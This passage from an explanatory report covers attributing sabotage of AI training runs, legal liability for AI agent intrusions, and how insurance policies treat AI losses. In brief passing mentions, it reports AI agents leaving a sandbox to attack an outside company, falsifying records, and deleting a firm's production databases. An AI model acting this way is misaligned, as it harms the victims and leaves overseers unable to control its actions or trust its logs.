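The best-documented cases of sabotaged training runs involve interns and employees, but a state might have a stronger motive if it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this fear could keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back from an aggressive bid for dominance through superintelligence because it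 knows its rivals can sabotage the project. Those rivals might start with spying and covert attacks that degrade training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, physical strikes on data centres.

Attribution differs here from attribution of ordinary attacks because the saboteur may want the victim to understand what happened. If engineers blame a ruined run on faulty chips, the sabotage has delayed the project but warned nobody. Stuxnet is a precedent. Baliga and colleagues recount that for more than a year the Iranians blamed their broken centrifuges on bad parts, incompetence or sabotage from within. But a saboteur who makes the message clear also gives the victim a reason to retaliate.

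The opposite mistake, taking a fault for an attack, is more dangerous. Large runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government could suspect sabotage. Suppose that faults cause 50 failures of a certain kind for every one caused by sabotage, and that investigators find a clue 20 times as common in sabotage as in faults. The odds of sabotage are then 20 to 50, a probability of about 29%. An official who starts from even odds because tensions are high would use the same clue to put the probability at about 95%. A third party that wanted two states to fight could also plant the clue.

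Critics doubt that the threat would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states could not observe each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are visible, but a breakthrough in algorithms might not be, so a state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Also in 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons and warned that threats of preventive attack could be destabilising. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information and that spying can provide much of the information states need.

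The critics' point about observation seems the strongest, since ideas are much harder to observe than missiles. It also applies after an attack, because a state that can't tell how close its rival is to a breakthrough probably can't tell how much its sabotage achieved, and may be tempted to strike again. Better fault records would help the victim avoid making a false accusation, but other governments would believe the records only if someone outside the project could check them.

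### When an AI agent did it

If an AI agent carried out an attack, establishing who operated the account means identifying both the model that acted and the people who set it up, gave it its instructions and permissions, or switched off its safeguards. These people may be the model's developer, a customer, a testing contractor, or a stranger who hid instructions in a web page that the agent read.

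Several traditional clues to who was responsible are less useful when an AI agent carried out the activity. An agent can work at any hour, write in any language and produce new code for each target, so schedules, slang and reused tools reveal less about the people behind it. Skill is also a weaker clue, because an unskilled person with a capable agent can do what once required an experienced team. When hundreds of agents share one account, as they may in a test, investigators can't tell from a login record which agent acted.

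Agents also leave transcripts of their commands and reasoning, which human intruders don't. But agents can falsify records, as they did in the Hugging Face case, so investigators also need records that the agent can't alter. The most important are those showing who started the run, what the agent's instructions were, which systems it could access and what alerts staff received.

An AI agent can't be guilty of a crime, so criminal responsibility has to rest with a person. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, considers how the UK's Computer Misuse Act would apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. The basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised. Another section covers causing an act "to be done", which could include using an agent. That section also covers recklessness about the harm an act may do, but only if the person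 knows the act is unauthorised. Someone who had no idea that the agent would attack an outside system has probably committed neither offence. A person who deliberately uses an agent to break in is much easier to prosecute.

Civil claims fit better because a court can decide whether the company took reasonable care, and whether its failure to do so caused the damage, without deciding what the agent intended. The victim would examine how the company designed the test, which safeguards it removed and how well it isolated the machines. The victim could also argue vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer knew nothing. According to Mondaq, nobody has yet tested whether this extends to AI agents. If it did, a victim would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew.

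Without such a rule, much would depend on when staff learned what the agent was doing, as it did for the crew of the Eagle S. The Finnish decision interprets the law of the sea and sets no precedent for software. But a company would struggle to call an intrusion an unforeseeable accident if its alert log showed that staff had seen the agent leave its sandbox and let it continue.

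## What does insurance cover, and what evidence does it demand?

A company can often recover part of a loss from its insurer without proving who caused it, because most policies base coverage on what happened. The attacker's identity does matter if a policy excludes attacks by states.

### Which policy covers which harm?

Property insurance covers a company's buildings and equipment, and sometimes its data. Crime insurance covers stolen money and goods, including theft by employees. Cyber insurance mainly covers a company's own costs after a security breach. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* lists these costs as ransom payments, lost income, system recovery, forensic investigations and legal costs, and says lost income is usually the largest part of a claim. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims that a company's product or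 service was faulty. Commercial general liability insurance covers injuries and damage to other people's physical property.

| Harm | Policy to check first | What it may pay for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut link | Property, or cover for failures at suppliers | Repairs and lost income | Someone else owns the cable, or the outage is short |
| A corrupted run that the company must repeat | Property if it includes data, or cyber | Restoring data, extra computing | The cost may not exceed the share that the company bears itself |
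| Stolen weights | Cyber | Investigators and lawyers | Policies commonly exclude the value of the secret |
| Damage to an outside company | The victim's cyber policy, or the AI company's E&O policy | The victim's costs, or compensation | Someone has to show that the AI company was careless |

Property and cyber insurance can both fail to cover a cut cable. Property insurers often exclude lines far from the policyholder's buildings, and an anchor breaking a cable is not a cyberattack. If a telecoms company owns the cable, the AI company needs contingent business interruption cover, which pays for income lost through a supplier's failure. However, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from the failure of critical infrastructure.

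Whether insurance covers a corrupted training run depends largely on how the policy treats data. The drug company Merck's property policies counted the "distortion or corruption of any computer data" as physical damage, according to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). An altered checkpoint would fit that wording well. Other property policies exclude data, and a cyber policy that pays only to restore a backup is little help if every checkpoint saved after the corruption has the same fault.

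The cost of repeating the run must also exceed the retention, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating ten days of work on 16,000 chips costs about $7.7 million. With a $10 million retention, the company would recover money only if the repeat took longer than thirteen days.

Cyber policies may not cover damage by a person or program that had permission to access the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The agent used an access token with too many permissions, so there was no intruder, and the deletion may not have been an insured event. An agent that ruined a training run it was allowed to manage would raise the same problem.

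When an agent attacks an outside company, the victim is usually better insured than the agent's operator. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, uses the Hugging Face intrusion as its example. Typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, so a victim in Hugging Face's position may well be covered. The operator's cyber policy may cover liability for a "system failure", but an agent acting outside the operator's systems may not fit that definition. An errors and omissions (E&O) policy generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent.

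Many policies also exclude intentional acts by the policyholder. Stewarts argues that policyholders should start from the position that intent is a human state of mind, so an agent's "deliberate" attack is not the company's intentional act. Courts may still consider what the people supervising the agent intended.

### Why the value of stolen weights is hard to insure

Crime policies commonly cover only money, securities and physical goods, and many expressly exclude trade secrets. Cyber policies commonly exclude the market value of intellectual property. If its model weights are stolen, a company can therefore expect help paying for the investigation and legal costs, but not compensation for losing its advantage over competitors.

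Insurers avoid covering the theft of model weights because the loss is hard to measure. The owner still has the weights and can keep selling access to the model. Suppose a model cost $80 million to train and earns $2 billion a year. The owner may lose almost nothing if the thief never uses the copy, but would lose $200 million in revenue if a rival used it to take 5% of the owner's sales for two years. The training cost is a poor guide to the loss in either case.

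The owner would also have to prove that sales fell because of the stolen copy, rather than because the rival had trained a good model itself. Proving this could take years, but cover for lost income usually ends after a fixed period. The owner can use a log to prove that someone copied the weights, but not to prove how much the copy was worth to whoever took it.

### From notice to payment

Merck's claim is unusually well documented. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that spread through Ukrainian accounting software, infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. The claim then went through the usual stages:

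1. Notice. Merck told its insurers about the loss in July 2017.
2. Reservation of rights. The insurers replied that they might refuse to pay. In March 2018 most of them named a possible reason, an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action".
3. Proof of loss. The policyholder documents the amount, often in a sworn statement. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.
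4. Decision. The policyholder has to show that the loss falls within the policy, and the insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies. Merck sued at the beginning of August 2018, and most of the insurers refused to pay later that month.
5. Payment. The insurer subtracts the retention and pays the rest up to the policy's limit. Merck's programme had limits totalling $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million.

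The appeal court ruled in May 2023, almost six years after the attack.

Cover for lost income usually also has a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours in cyber policies. A four-minute outage on a link would produce no claim, even if it crashed an expensive training job.

The number of "events" can decide whether a policy pays anything. Suppose an AI company has a liability policy with a $10 million retention per event, and its agents break into three firms, each of which claims $6 million. If the break-ins count as one event, the insurer pays $8 million. If they count as three, each claim is below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. It suggests that AI policies specify what makes several losses count as one event,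 such as a single bad dataset.

Coverage also depends on timing. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains that E&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, but may exclude conduct before a retroactive date. If a company negligently let a backdoor into its model in 2025 and customers sue in 2027, a policy with a retroactive date in 2026 won't pay. After a merger, the old policy may exclude claims that involve any later conduct, while the new one excludes earlier conduct, so a backdoor planted before the merger and triggered after it could be covered by neither.

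Before selling a policy, insurers ask about the applicant's security. Halbreich warns that the answers can become warranties, meaning promises that let the insurer deny a claim if they are untrue. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. An AI company that writes "two people approve every export of weights" should check that this is also true at night and for automated accounts.

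### What logs can prove, and to whom

A tamper-evident log can help at several of these stages. Countersigned tree heads can help establish when an outage began, and so whether it outlasted the waiting period. Replays can identify the last good checkpoint, which shows how much of a run the company had to repeat. Access records can show which customers an intruder affected. If outsiders hold evidence that nobody has since rewritten the records, an insurer has less reason to suspect that the policyholder invented or exaggerated the loss.

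Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and AI companies, want insurers to require logs of models' inputs, outputs and tool use. Without these logs, an insurer's investigators may have little evidence beyond the policyholder's account. Insurers also can't apply some exclusions without logs. For example, if a policy excludes errors from another company's underlying model, an investigator may have to rerun the recorded prompts on that model alone to see whether it repeats the mistake.

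The same records can defeat a claim. They may show that one person approved an export when the company had promised in its insurance application that two would, or that staff saw an alert months before the company bought the policy. The insurer can then argue that the company misdescribed its security, concealed a known problem or gave notice too late. A company in OpenAI's position would have to explain why it let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

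Companies may respond by writing less down. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. This is risky because a policyholder has to prove its loss before the insurer has to prove anything. The policyholder would do better to keep the log and describe its security accurately.

There is no clear public evidence that any insurer requires tamper-evident logs for AI systems. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory logging, which suggests that it is not yet standard. Individual insurers may ask for it in questionnaires or negotiated policies, which are rarely public.

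### War and state-backed attacks

Merck's insurers relied on a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. In February 2018 the American and British governments had publicly blamed Russia's military for NotPetya. Kroll, the insurers' consultant, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were "very likely" behind it. US intelligence analysts are not allowed to combine a confidence level with a probability in this way.

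The appeal court held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian software supplier and its customers, even if a state was behind it. The court therefore did not need to decide who was responsible. Courts in New Jersey read exclusions narrowly, and the trial judge had noted that insurers knew about cyberattacks but had not changed their wording. The ruling applied to about $699 million of cover from eight insurers, because others had already settled. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

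Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a law firm's critique, says the decision wrongly limits the clause to "traditional" warfare, because the clause does not contain the word "traditional". That is a fair point about the text, but a company buying property insurance could hardly have guessed that "hostile" included malware in its accounting software. Insurers can avoid the dispute by writing clearer clauses.

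Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, has required such clauses in standalone cyber policies since March 2023. Latham & Watkins' *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* (2023) explains that they must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. They must also set out a "robust basis" for attributing an attack. Lloyd's' *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) sorts the clauses into seven types:

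| Type | What it excludes | Allowed in new insurance policies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyberattacks | Yes |
| 2 | Those that are part of a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Yes |
| 3 | As type 2, but outside a war it still covers losses beyond the impaired state | Yes |
| 4 | As type 3, but it also covers wartime attacks outside the warring states | Not since January 2025 |
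| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but impairment requires a military response and broad damage to infrastructure | Yes |
| 6 | Less than Lloyd's requires, with temporary permission | Only until the permission expires |
| 7 | Less than Lloyd's requires, or nothing | Not since July 2024 |

Whether insurance covers stolen model weights can depend on which war exclusion the policy contains. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model from a data centre in Texas, Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025) would rule out paying even for the investigation, because it excludes every cyber operation by a state. The association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), whose text dates from January 2023, also counts copying information as a cyber operation, but outside a war it applies only if the operation has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's essential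 services, security or defence. Stealing weights disrupts no essential service, though an insurer could argue that losing a model with exceptional hacking skills harms national security. The clause does not settle the point.

Clauses also differ on attribution. Under Exclusion No. 4, both sides must consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include a formal statement by the government of the country where the affected computer is located. The insurer still has to prove its case. Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) describes earlier model clauses that made the affected government's view the main factor. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) likewise directs both sides to that government's position. According to a Lloyd's Market Association list, clauses from the insurer Beazley and the broker Marsh have no attribution wording, so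 insurers that use them must explain to Lloyd's how they would handle attribution.

Relying on a government to say who was responsible is simple, but governments may stay silent for diplomatic reasons or to protect their sources. Relying on all reasonable evidence avoids the wait but invites disputes between experts. If the insurer's experts are only 41% sure that a government gave the order, the exclusion would usually fail in a civil court, which requires more than 50%.

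An invented claim shows what this uncertainty costs. A company loses $200 million and has a policy with a $10 million retention and a limit of $100 million above it. The loss exceeds the retention by $190 million, so the insurer owes the full $100 million and the company bears the other $100 million. If there is a 40% chance that a court would apply the exclusion, the claim is worth

0.6 × $100 million = $60 million

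in expectation. If each side expects to spend $5 million on a lawsuit, the company gains from any settlement above $55 million, and the insurer from any below $65 million. Records that pointed to an employee and cut the chance of exclusion to 10% would raise the claim's value to $90 million. Records that pointed to a foreign intelligence service and raised the chance to 80% would lower it to $20 million.

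### AI exclusions and AI policies

Most policies do not mention AI and may cover losses from it by default, which insurers call silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard American policy language, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if the injury arises out of generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes a broader form, CG 40 47, which also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

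Both forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". Almost all of an AI developer's products fit that definition, so the broader form could remove most of the cover the developer bought the policy for. A hotel or a factory would lose cover for one kind of risk.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions they file. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told a regulator it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately, while WR Berkley proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody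 would know how widely insurers use the ISO forms until more policies came up for renewal.

After the agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Reuters found that cyber insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording, but that most were clarifying cover rather than excluding AI. QBE said its cyber policies still cover ordinary cyber incidents caused by AI. Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, such as for one model failing at many customers at once, or for an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Even a cyber policy that expressly includes AI may pay little for it. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million programme that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

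A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, mainly against errors, poor performance and copyright claims. Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities before insuring it and declines to cover medical diagnostics, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Munich Re covers model errors for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

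Tampering could also give insurers grounds to dispute claims under these policies. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If an intruder replaces that model with a poisoned one, the insurer could argue that it never insured the model that caused the damage. An approval log with the manifest's hash would help show which model the company meant to run, but also that a different one was running. Buyers should therefore ask for wording that covers unauthorised changes to a declared model.

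### Compulsory cover and a public backstop

The largest developers cannot buy enough insurance for a catastrophe. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI had about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

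Trout proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of liability insurance for named catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that would do little to make the parent more careful. Trout expects the rule to push developers to found a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would inspect its members and pay for safety research. Trout expects much less from a broad rule with coverage limits of around $100 million, because big companies would use captives and other insurers would exclude the catastrophes.

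A government could cover losses beyond what private insurers can bear. Trout and colleagues point to American nuclear power, where insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, reactor operators jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that compulsory insurance keeps premiums down, because low-risk companies cannot opt out and leave insurers with only high-risk ones.

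Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. However, Anthropic's own filing supports the claim that cover is scarce.

Correlated losses are the hardest problem for private insurers. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. Its payouts should average $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million. If all the customers depend on one model that fails once a century, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and $10 billion in the other. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply more than 80% of the models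 businesses use. A mutual of five developers would not spread this risk much, so correlated losses are an argument for a public backstop rather than purely private cover.

Insurers also lack data on past losses. If ten developers operated for five years without a catastrophe, the true annual risk for each could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Waiting for more data may not help, since models change faster than loss records accumulate. Nuclear insurers have engineers inspect each plant and base the price partly on what they find, and AI insurers could use safety tests similarly. But a test measures only the failures its designers thought of. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects annual premiums of 6–10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of coverage, and hardly any offers much above $500 million.

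Moral hazard means that insured companies take less care because someone else will pay. Insurers try to counter it with retentions, inspections and higher prices for careless customers, but researchers disagree about how well this works. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. The comparison does not prove that insurance limited losses, because more careful companies may be more likely to buy it.

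A public backstop can make moral hazard worse if it is free. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism programme created after the 11 September 2001 attacks as a straight subsidy, and say there is some evidence that it had this effect. But they argue that governments would probably rescue the economy after an AI disaster anyway, so developers already benefit from a promise they don't pay for. A backstop with premiums and security requirements would at least charge them for it. This is a good argument for attaching conditions, although a government would find the risk as hard to price as insurers do.

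Compulsory catastrophe cover would have paid nothing after the Hugging Face intrusion, because the damage was far too small. Liability insurance also would not compensate a developer for its own stolen weights or ruined training run.
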